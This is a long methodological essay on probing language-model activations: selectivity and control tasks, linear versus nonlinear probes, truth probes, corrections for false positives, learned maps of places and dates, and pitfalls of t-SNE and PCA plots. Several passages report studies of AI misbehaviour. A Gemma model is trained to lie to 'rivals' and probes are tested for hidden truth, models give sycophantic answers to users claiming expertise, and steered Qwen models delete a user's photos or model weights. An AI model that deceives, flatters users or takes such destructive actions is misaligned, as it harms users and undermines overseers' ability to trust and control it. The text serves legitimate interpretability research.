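Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, and another scores 90% and 60%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, against 30 for the second. The first probe reached 92% on random labels by memorising them and could have reached most of its 97% the same way, so the second probe's 90% is stronger evidence that the activations carry grammatical information. Subtracting the scores is fair only if guessing is equally easy with real and random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) ensures this by drawing the random labels in the same proportions as the real ones.

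Control tasks have their own problems. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the control unlike language and relatively trivial. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), reading a model through a prompt scored about 74% on random labels. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Subtracting the control score assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. But the activations contain the word's identity, and a method that reads it easily will also learn random labels easily.

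Selectivity is therefore most useful when the control matches a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For a truth probe trained on cities, a similar control might give each country a random label.

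### Linear and nonlinear probes

A sufficiently flexible probe can do the computing itself. Suppose a layer has two units that are each either 0 or 1, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. This is an exclusive-or. A linear probe adds up weighted activations and applies a threshold, and it can get at most three of the four combinations right. A probe that can also multiply gets all four right with

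h₁ + h₂ − 2·h₁·h₂

The multiplying probe computed the concept itself, so its success doesn't mean that the network did. The information may still be present even though the linear probe failed to read it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes scored only 62–75% when predicting whether a disc was black or white, but 99% when predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The two labellings are related by an exclusive-or, since a disc is black if it belongs to the current player on black's turn or to the opponent on white's turn. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network didn't track the board, or that it did so in some complicated nonlinear way.

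The preference for linear probes rests partly on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers every feature a network uses, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of supporting examples but is very hard to refute, and success with one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. Lee and colleagues also note that the main theoretical arguments for linearity cover only a network's last layer, while most probes read from middle layers. It therefore seems safer to test each feature for linearity than to assume it.

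Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks (MLPs) at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. The opposing argument is that the best available predictor gives the closest estimate of how much information a layer holds, and a weaker probe misses some of it. Both views can be right, because a linear probe tests whether a later layer could pick up the concept in one simple step, while an MLP tests whether the information is there at all. The MLP's test is less interesting when the input already determines the answer.

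Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the choice of probe from a principle. The coordinates of a hidden layer are partly arbitrary. If a network stored h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ in place of h₁ and h₂, and adjusted its output weights to compensate, its outputs would be exactly the same. Lee and Kondor prove that, under certain conditions, whenever two networks produce the same output scores through a linear final step, their last hidden layers are related by an affine map, meaning an invertible linear transformation plus a shift. They argue that a family of probes should not depend on which version of the coordinates the network happens to have. For every probe f in the family and every affine map g, the family should also contain the probe that gives the same scores in the new coordinates:

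f′(h′) = f(g⁻¹(h′)), where h′ = g(h)

Linear probes with a constant term pass this test, but probes restricted to one unit fail it because the old h₁ is now half the sum of the two new coordinates. Lee and Kondor also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite set. The only families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs, which is enough to compute an exclusive-or.

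This gives a principled order in which to try probes, but no rule for when to stop. The theorem also concerns the last hidden layer. A full degree-2 probe on 4,096 units has about 8.4 million coefficients, so Lee and Kondor use a few products of linear readings instead. On a task that required comparing two tokens, one such product raised the AUROC by 17 to 20 points over a linear probe. Such a gain could mean that the network stores the two items separately and the probe compares them.

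The same doubt applies to the evidence that truth itself needs nonlinear probes. To stop probes from using cues such as answer length, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained probes to predict whether the added word was appropriate. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the added word was enough to predict this alone. MLPs beat every linear probe on the original trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.71 for the best linear probe on Gemma-2-2b. They also did best in five of six tests on other question sets. But the word is appropriate when it is "True" and the answer is correct, or "False" and the answer is incorrect, which is a reversed exclusive-or. A linear probe can predict this only if the network has already combined the word with the answer's correctness,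 whereas an MLP can combine them itself. The MLP would therefore have an advantage even if correctness itself were perfectly linear.

### What truth probes read

Probes trained on simple facts can generalize widely. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, each using one of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four, which would be hard to explain by wording alone.

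A probe can classify the statements it was trained for almost perfectly without detecting truth. Poulis and colleagues took their probe for statements like "Paris is in France" and applied it to negated ones like "Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probe scored nearly every true negation below nearly every false one. This would be expected if it detected whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when the sentence contains no "not". By the middle layers the problem had disappeared. An earlier study examined only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space, with one direction that flips under negation and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the flipping direction dominates in earlier layers and fades in later ones, so layer 12 seems to be partway through that change.

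Even the later probes scored poorly on statements that require several steps. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. The harder statements were also longer, and the study did not measure how well the model could answer them, so the low scores may partly reflect the model's own errors.

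The prompt matters as well. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Angles between probes can mislead, however. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and two probes that differ only where the activations barely vary will give nearly identical scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison of probes a and b by the covariance Σ of the test data:

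cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

This measure's predictions of how well a probe would transfer had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Poulis and colleagues also tested transfer directly and found sharp drops at some layers, so the effect of the prompt is real even if the angles exaggerate it.

Probes failed most clearly on lies. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and labelled these as lies. They also told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled its true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored around 0.55 on both sets. The score for the dishonest persona is hard to explain simply. A probe that detected truth should have scored near 0, since the labels were reversed, and one that detected compliance with the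 instruction should have scored near 1. In the cases of agreement, the model may not have been lying, because it may have treated the user's claimed expertise as evidence.

A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions coexist with narrower ones, and that training on one kind of statement tends to pick up a mixture of both. The results fit this conclusion, but a weighted sum of several narrow directions could also do well on every dataset that contributed training examples. A stronger test would be to leave one kind of lie out of training and see whether the probe still detects it. These scores also don't show whether the model uses the directions.

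*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily a failed truth probe can make it seem that a model hides the truth. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model until it lied to rivals every time, then trained a linear probe for the true value on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006.

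In conversations with allies, however, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained on these conversations could be reading either one. With rivals the two are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it ranked the true values perfectly. It could not have derived the truth from the prescribed answer and the listener's role, because that would again require an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute. The activations therefore still contained the true value. But the value was also in the prompt, so the probe may have read little more than a stored copy. In a version where the model had to infer the value, none of the tested models deceived reliably.

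Refitting a probe for each new condition creates a related problem. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 variants of its instructions. On one variant, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe fitted once on a reference prompt had 0.986 on the same conversations. Both had a perfect AUROC on conversations with allies. Researchers comparing prompts or stages of training should at least report results from one fixed probe alongside those from the refitted probes.

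### False positives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found task-related activity in parts of its brain. The analysis had tested many locations separately without correcting for the number of tests.

The same mistake is easy to make with probes, because there are so many layers, tokens, concepts and types of probe to try. With 32 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.0016. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduced the salmon result in a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. With 300 sentences from film reviews and no correction,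 some principal components of the activations appeared related to whether a review was positive.

A correction removes flukes like these, but probes can beat guessing on a random network for a less accidental reason. Each word still produces its own vector, so an average over the sentence retains traces of words such as "awful". So a correction cannot replace the untrained baseline. *Dead Salmons* turns that baseline into a significance test by fitting the same probe to B networks with random weights and calculating

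p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to test at the 0.05 level. With 100, the paper found that sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer but did not significantly beat probes on the random networks at any layer. Part-of-speech probes did so only at the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the words.

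Shuffling the labels is a weaker test because it only rules out luck. Bhandari and colleagues compared each probe's score with the scores from 1,000 shuffles and required p ≤ 0.001. One probe passed with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A probe this weak can be highly significant if there are enough test examples.

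## Reading a map of places and dates

The most famous result from probing a language model is a map of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and plotted where the probes placed thousands of towns, lakes and buildings. The continents are easy to recognize. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models learn coherent representations of the real world, not just a large collection of superficial statistics. They also released their data, so Barenholtz could repeat the analysis with static embeddings, which contain only such statistics.

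### From names to coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names. Three contained places: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The others contained 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines with their publication dates. They gave each name to the model, usually with no other text, and saved the residual stream at the name's last token in every layer.

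Their probe was a ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the activation vector for one name, and the matching row of Y holds its latitude and longitude, or its date. The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could fit the quirks of individual training examples.

For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the R² on names the probe had not seen was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. For dates, it was 0.84 for historical figures, 0.89 for songs, films and books, and 0.75 for headlines. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten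 random tokens before the name made the predictions noticeably worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that none of this shows the model uses the information, so they also looked for single units whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One such unit in Llama-2-7B, the smallest model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held the unit at a series of fixed values. The predicted decade changed with the unit's value for each of the three works they tried.

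They also set four units to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten positions in a set of Wikipedia articles where each change hurt the model's predictions most. For one unit, these were mostly in descriptions of climates. For another, they included several sentences that should have ended in "Europe". The lists make the units look very geographical, but they show only the extreme cases, as lists of strongest inputs do.

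Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They only conjectured that these ingredients belong to a fuller model of the world that Llama-2 uses for prediction.

Some readers went much further, and Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues responded in *Position* (2024) by drawing a rough world map from a small network with random weights. The network's input included noisy copies of the coordinates, so their map confirms that a linear probe can recover what the input already contains. An untrained copy of the taxi-route model in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) confirms this too, with an R² of about 0.5 for street coordinates, compared with 0.99 after training. Llama-2 receives only a place's name, so the important baseline is how much the words in the name reveal about the place's location.

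### The same names as static vectors

Barenholtz used the same world places and historical figures as Gurnee and Tegmark, the same split between training and test names, and the same type of probe, but replaced the activations with averages of word vectors. An earlier comparison, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), had found that small language models were no better than word vectors at locating cities. Gurnee and Tegmark had discounted it because it covered only a few hundred cities and no large models.

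The averaged vectors recovered about half of the variance in coordinates and predicted year of death with an R² between 0.42 and 0.57. To explain this, Barenholtz checked which common words had vectors similar to those of place names farther east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", western places to the names of American universities, and southern places to "dengue". Although none of these words is a coordinate, similarity to many of them correlated with latitude or longitude, at up to 0.45. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that regularities of this kind can produce map-like layouts.

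An average of word vectors cannot distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. These are the results for the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector:

| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
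|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors achieve as high an R² as Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open language model, on places, and about as high an R² as Llama-2-7B on years of death. An R² of 0.8 is therefore not evidence that a network has done more than retrieve what texts associate with a name.

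The article vectors have two big advantages over a language model. Each vector is already matched to the right place or person, whereas a language model has to infer from a few tokens which one a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which was the source of the list of places. Barenholtz presents them as proof that associations can be enough to reach these scores, not as a fair comparison with Llama-2.

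The language models compare much better with the article vectors when error is measured in kilometres. Pythia has almost the same R² as the article vectors but less than half their median error. This is possible because R² depends on squared errors, so misplacing one town by 10,000 km lowers it as much as misplacing a hundred towns by 1,000 km. Pythia seems to place most names quite precisely and a few very badly. Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of the article vectors', which is a large advantage for locating places.

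Most of this precision comes from the network's processing. Llama-2's input token vectors, before any layer has acted on them, are static embeddings. Averaged over the tokens in a place's name, they give an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, no better than ordinary word vectors. By layer 24, both figures are 0.88 for the same places. The network has computed something about each place, but it could be the place's identity, its country, or its position on a map.

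### A predictor that knows only the country

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out how a probe could produce a world map from a model that has none. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no information about where the countries are. Let f_c be 1 for a place in country c and 0 for any other place. A linear probe can then learn

predicted latitude = Σ_c (average latitude of country c) · f_c

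and do the same for longitude. Each place would land at the centre of its country and the plot would look like a world map, but all of its geography would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

Barenholtz calculated how well such a predictor would score. It receives each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the training set. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any Llama-2 model. Apart from small differences between the training and test places, this R² is

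1 − (variance within countries) / (total variance)

and most of the variance in coordinates lies between countries.

Suppose one country has towns at longitudes 0 and 2, and another has towns at 100 and 102. The total variance is 2,501 and the variance within countries is 1. Someone who knew only each town's country would guess 1 for the towns in the first and 101 for those in the second, and get an R² of 0.9996 without knowing which of two neighbouring towns is farther east. Someone who got every distance between the towns right but placed all four 20 degrees too far east would get an R² of only 0.84.

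An R² of 0.9 for coordinates supports the claim that the activations reveal roughly which part of the world a place is in, but it doesn't show that they work like a map at any finer scale. The same score could result if Llama-2 merely sorted places into countries or if it encoded a slightly noisy map. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the predicted coordinates within individual countries.

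Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlated what was left. A predictor that uses only the country scores 0 on this measure. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. On ordering places within continents, Llama-2 scored 0.80 for latitude, but a predictor that uses only the country scores 0.92.

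Another of Barenholtz's experiments shows that these figures understate what the activations contain. The original probe was trained on all places at once, so it mostly fitted the differences between countries. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on what was left. The R² fell to 0.01 or less, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

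R² would fall this far even for a perfect map, because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so no probe could score much above 0.04 after this removal. A correlation of 0.55 within countries corresponds to an R² of about 0.55² × 0.04, or 0.012. The correlations are more informative, and they suggest that Llama-2 has a moderate amount of information about where places lie within a country. Part of this information overlaps with word vectors. Removing that part too lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing an equally large random part instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

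This finer information may still amount to sorting places into regions instead of countries. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that searches for the smooth functions of location that a linear readout can predict best, whether or not these are latitude and longitude. In Llama-2-7B, it found functions that single out many individual US states, and a linear readout predicted its best function better than latitude or longitude. This resembles Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that models use a mesh of reference points at several scales and describe each place by the points nearest to it. If that is right, the choice between country labels and a map is too simple, because a fine enough set of overlapping regions can provide much of the information that a map does.

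For historical figures, Barenholtz used centuries in place of countries. Knowing a person's century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, and no representation ordered people well within a century. But this comparison is less revealing than the one for countries, because a century is just a rounded date, whereas one can know that a town is in Peru without knowing where Peru is. Guessing the middle of the right century gives an average error of about 25 years, which would be impressive accuracy for a timeline. The probe on Llama-2 had a median error of 84 years, so it often gets the century wrong.

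### Leaving out whole regions

A probe that learns each country's position from its training labels should poorly predict the locations of places in a country missing from those labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country out of the training data at a time. For each place, they measured the proximity error, which is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 0.5 for random predictions.

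For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out a country raised the average error for its places from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a US state raised it from 0.12 to 0.19, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from chance. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference. The probe tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model had learned a layout of its own, which the probe converted into human coordinates. They added that broader regions could also explain the result, because with France missing, for example, the probe could still use activation directions for Europe or the Alps.

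Barenholtz made this much harder by leaving out a whole continent. Predictions from every representation were then worse than guessing the average of the missing coordinates. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe −0.52 and −0.89, and the article vectors −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median longitude error there was about 152 degrees.

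This failure rules out a single straight direction for longitude that works everywhere. It is weaker evidence against a map of some other shape. If Llama-2 stored longitude as a circle, as on a globe, a linear probe trained without the Americas would put most American places near the middle of the other continents, an error about as large as the one Barenholtz found. But latitude doesn't wrap around, and the probe failed there too. When Europe was left out of its training data, it got European latitudes wrong by a median of 34 degrees, roughly the difference in latitude between Paris and Timbuktu.

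The language models did better on dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left out each in turn. Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The errors were much smaller for the three middle periods than for the earliest and latest ones. This suggests that the probes can estimate dates that fall between known ones, but not dates outside that range.

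Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that the language models that best remember places are not always the best at generalizing to new areas. They used text from Airbnb listings to train models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, but withheld parts of each city. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best at recalling descriptions of locations from their training. Models that received a continuous numerical encoding of the location did better in the withheld areas, so a test of only familiar areas would not have shown which models generalize better.

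### Directions from a handful of examples

Another way to keep a probe from supplying the geography itself is to give it very few labels. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. To build a time axis, they took the difference between the mean vectors of a few early texts and a few late ones. They then ranked every other text by the cosine of the angle between its vector and this axis. This procedure has no trained weights, so it cannot memorize each country's position.

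With only two pairs of places to define each axis, the scores of well-known sites correlated with their true longitude at 0.94 and their latitude at 0.80. With three pairs of speeches, the method put US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in roughly the right order. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1, was 0.79 for one model and 0.59 for another. These results make it unlikely that maps of this kind come mainly from the probe's training labels.

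These results do not rule out word associations, because Feuerstein and colleagues did not run the method on static embeddings. Some of the results look like what such associations would produce. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, possibly because the statue has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. On daily news from 2020 to 2025, the method could order dates between its examples but not dates outside their range. Feuerstein and colleagues attribute this to gradual changes in what the news was about, and doubt that the models have a universal axis for time.

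### Evidence from changing the activations

Static vectors can match a probe's score, but they have no later layers that could use the information. Barenholtz therefore leaves causal evidence out of the comparison. That evidence includes Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with a single time unit and experiments in which other researchers changed whole activation vectors.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the activations of GPT-Neo, a small language model, while it named the country a city is in. Accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points when they moved an activation so that a probe read a location closer to the true one, and fell almost to zero when they moved it the other way. They suggest the gain was small because the model was already doing about as well as it could. But the edits that lowered accuracy took 80 steps, which may also have damaged the activation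 in ways unrelated to geography.

A more specific edit is more convincing. Chen and colleagues changed the activation for Tokyo until the probe's output was the location of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, as expected if the edit had changed the city's location. But the effect was too small to change the top answer, and the scores came from a classifier the researchers had trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own text output.

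Modell traced a curve through Llama-2-7B's activations, with one point for each year from 1950 to 2020. When Modell added the vector for a chosen year to the activation for the title of a song, film or book, the release dates the model gave shifted towards that year. This worked in the early and middle layers but had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The model almost always still answered with a year, except when the chosen year was in the 1950s. These results suggest that Llama-2 uses something like a timeline when it dates these works.

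A model may not use the same timeline for other facts. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined questions whose answers depend on the year, such as who holds an office. When the researchers patched the subject's vector from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the answer moved towards the correct one for the first year. A general shift for that year, estimated from other subjects, recovered no more than about a quarter of this effect in any of the four models. Most of what the year changed was specific to the subject, which would be unexpected if the model simply moved every subject along a common time axis.

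### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same control to two claims about states that resemble feelings. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found a direction in 25 open models that separated sentences about painful situations from controls about fear, anger and other topics, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out sentences. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that conveyed an emotion without naming it. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used others that a different model had written to the same instructions. Word vectors picked the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for a random guess. Stories that avoid the word "desperate" evidently still contain other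 words associated with desperation. The language models did better than word vectors at telling pain from intense pleasant experiences, where word vectors had an AUROC of about 0.7. The comparison also doesn't test the behavioural results. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations of Qwen 2.5 models or fine-tuned them, the models chose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 51–94% of trials, up from 0–5%. The direction clearly affects behaviour, but Tagliabue and colleagues think it disrupts the models' avoidance of harm more than it makes them try to escape a painful state.

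## Plots and similarity matrices: where the visible shape comes from

Researchers made the world map in the previous section by fitting a probe to known coordinates. Other well-known pictures of activation space use no labels. For example, if one plots a language model's vectors for the twelve months along the two directions in which they vary most, the months form a circle in calendar order. Labels can't explain this circle, but it doesn't show that the network computes with a circle, because the shape also depends on the statistics of the training text and on the plotting method.

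### Plots of principal components

The first principal component is the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If C is the table of variances and covariances of the units, each component is a direction q that satisfies

C·q = λq

where λ is the variance along q. A plot of the first two components shows a share (λ₁ + λ₂) / (sum of all λ) of the total variance and discards the rest.

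Such a plot can shorten the distances between points but never lengthen them, so two points that are far apart on the page are at least that far apart in activation space. Two points that touch on the page may still be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out.

Principal components depend only on variances and covariances, which very different datasets can share. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate this with three sets of points that have the same principal components: a single cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

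### Plots that preserve neighbours

t-SNE and UMAP give up on distances in general and try to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. t-SNE first converts the distances d from each point i into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Close points get high probabilities. The method sets σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the user chooses. It then moves the points on the page until probabilities calculated from their distances there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP instead links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph and searches for a flat layout that gives a similar graph.

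t-SNE evens out the sizes of clusters because σᵢ is larger where points are sparse. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two came out about the same size. They also plotted 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions, which seemed to form distinct clusters at a perplexity of 2. When they plotted a compact cloud inside a diffuse one at a perplexity of 50, the diffuse cloud turned into a ring, which someone who saw only that plot could easily mistake for a circular feature.

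Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that even a perfectly clustered plot does not show how separate the clusters are in the original data. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of t-SNE's similarity formula by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Data with squared distances of 1 within clusters and 4 between them therefore has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots as data with squared distances of 1,001 and 1,004. Points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster in the first dataset, but only 0.15% farther apart in the second.

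Real activations can come close to the second case, because independent noise in thousands of units adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. This means t-SNE can reveal weak groups beneath a lot of noise, but also that the size of the gaps in the plot doesn't indicate the size of the gaps in the data. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells. They constructed a second dataset that had much weaker clusters but the same ranking of each cell's neighbours from nearest to farthest, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original.

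Small changes in the data can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the distances by about 1%. The resulting plots differed strikingly depending on which changes they chose. In another test, adding a single point at the centre of the data made two clear clusters disappear from the plot.

Researchers disagree about whether these plots are good for finding outliers. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, consider them suitable, partly because people in a user study found outliers best with these two methods. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and they found that it often puts distant outliers inside clusters. The formula suggests that this happens because σᵢ grows until even a remote point has its full number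 of neighbours. A t-SNE plot that shows no extreme outliers is therefore not evidence that the data have none.

Jeon and colleagues recommend principal components or multidimensional scaling for comparing distances, densities or the separation of classes. Multidimensional scaling arranges points so that distances on the page match the original ones. Of the 136 visual analytics papers Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for these comparisons. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

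UMAP may also split a continuous range into separate groups. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) describes a suspected case in DeepRx, a network that decodes radio signals. UMAP made the clusters of activations more compact, but the clusters did not correspond to meaningful differences in the radio channel.

### Activation atlases

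An activation atlas combines a neighbour-preserving plot with feature visualization. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million images through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector from one random position in each. They arranged these vectors on a plane with UMAP, laid a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average. In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill one area, and elsewhere the images along a path change from water to beaches to rocky cliffs.

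An atlas's contents depend on the sample of images, the UMAP settings, the grid cell size and the synthesis method. If a cell covers two unrelated groups, its average may be a vector that no real image produces. Carter and colleagues traced paths, such as the one from water to cliffs, on the flat layout, and say they do not know what route these paths take through activation space. Readers also cannot compare positions between the atlases of two layers, because similar features end up in unrelated places.

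The atlas was more convincing as a source of guesses to test on the network. In a comparison of grey whales with great white sharks, one synthesised image on the shark side seemed to combine a shark's teeth with the red stitching of a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, and the classification switched to the intended one for about two in five.

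### Similarity matrices and the circle of months

A similarity matrix has one row and one column for each input, and each cell gives the similarity between two inputs' activation vectors, usually measured by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The matrix covers every pair of inputs without projecting the vectors into two dimensions. However, it doesn't show which units produce the similarities, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every cell unchanged.

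A matrix of dot products also determines how the principal component plot looks. If we subtract the average vector from every input, the coordinate of input i on a component is √λ·v(i), where v is an eigenvector of the matrix (a pattern that the matrix only rescales) and λ is its eigenvalue (the scaling factor). Components with larger λ hold more of the variance.

Suppose the similarity between two months depends only on the gap between them. Let it be 1 for a month and itself, 0.5 for neighbouring months, including December and January, and 0 for all other pairs. Each row of the matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. This makes the matrix circulant, and the eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are always sines and cosines. To see why, number the months j from 0 to 11 and take a wave with k cycles per year, v(j) = cos(2πkj/12).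 Applying the matrix adds half of each neighbour's value to the month's own value:

v(j) + ½·[v(j−1) + v(j+1)] = [1 + cos(2πk/12)]·v(j)

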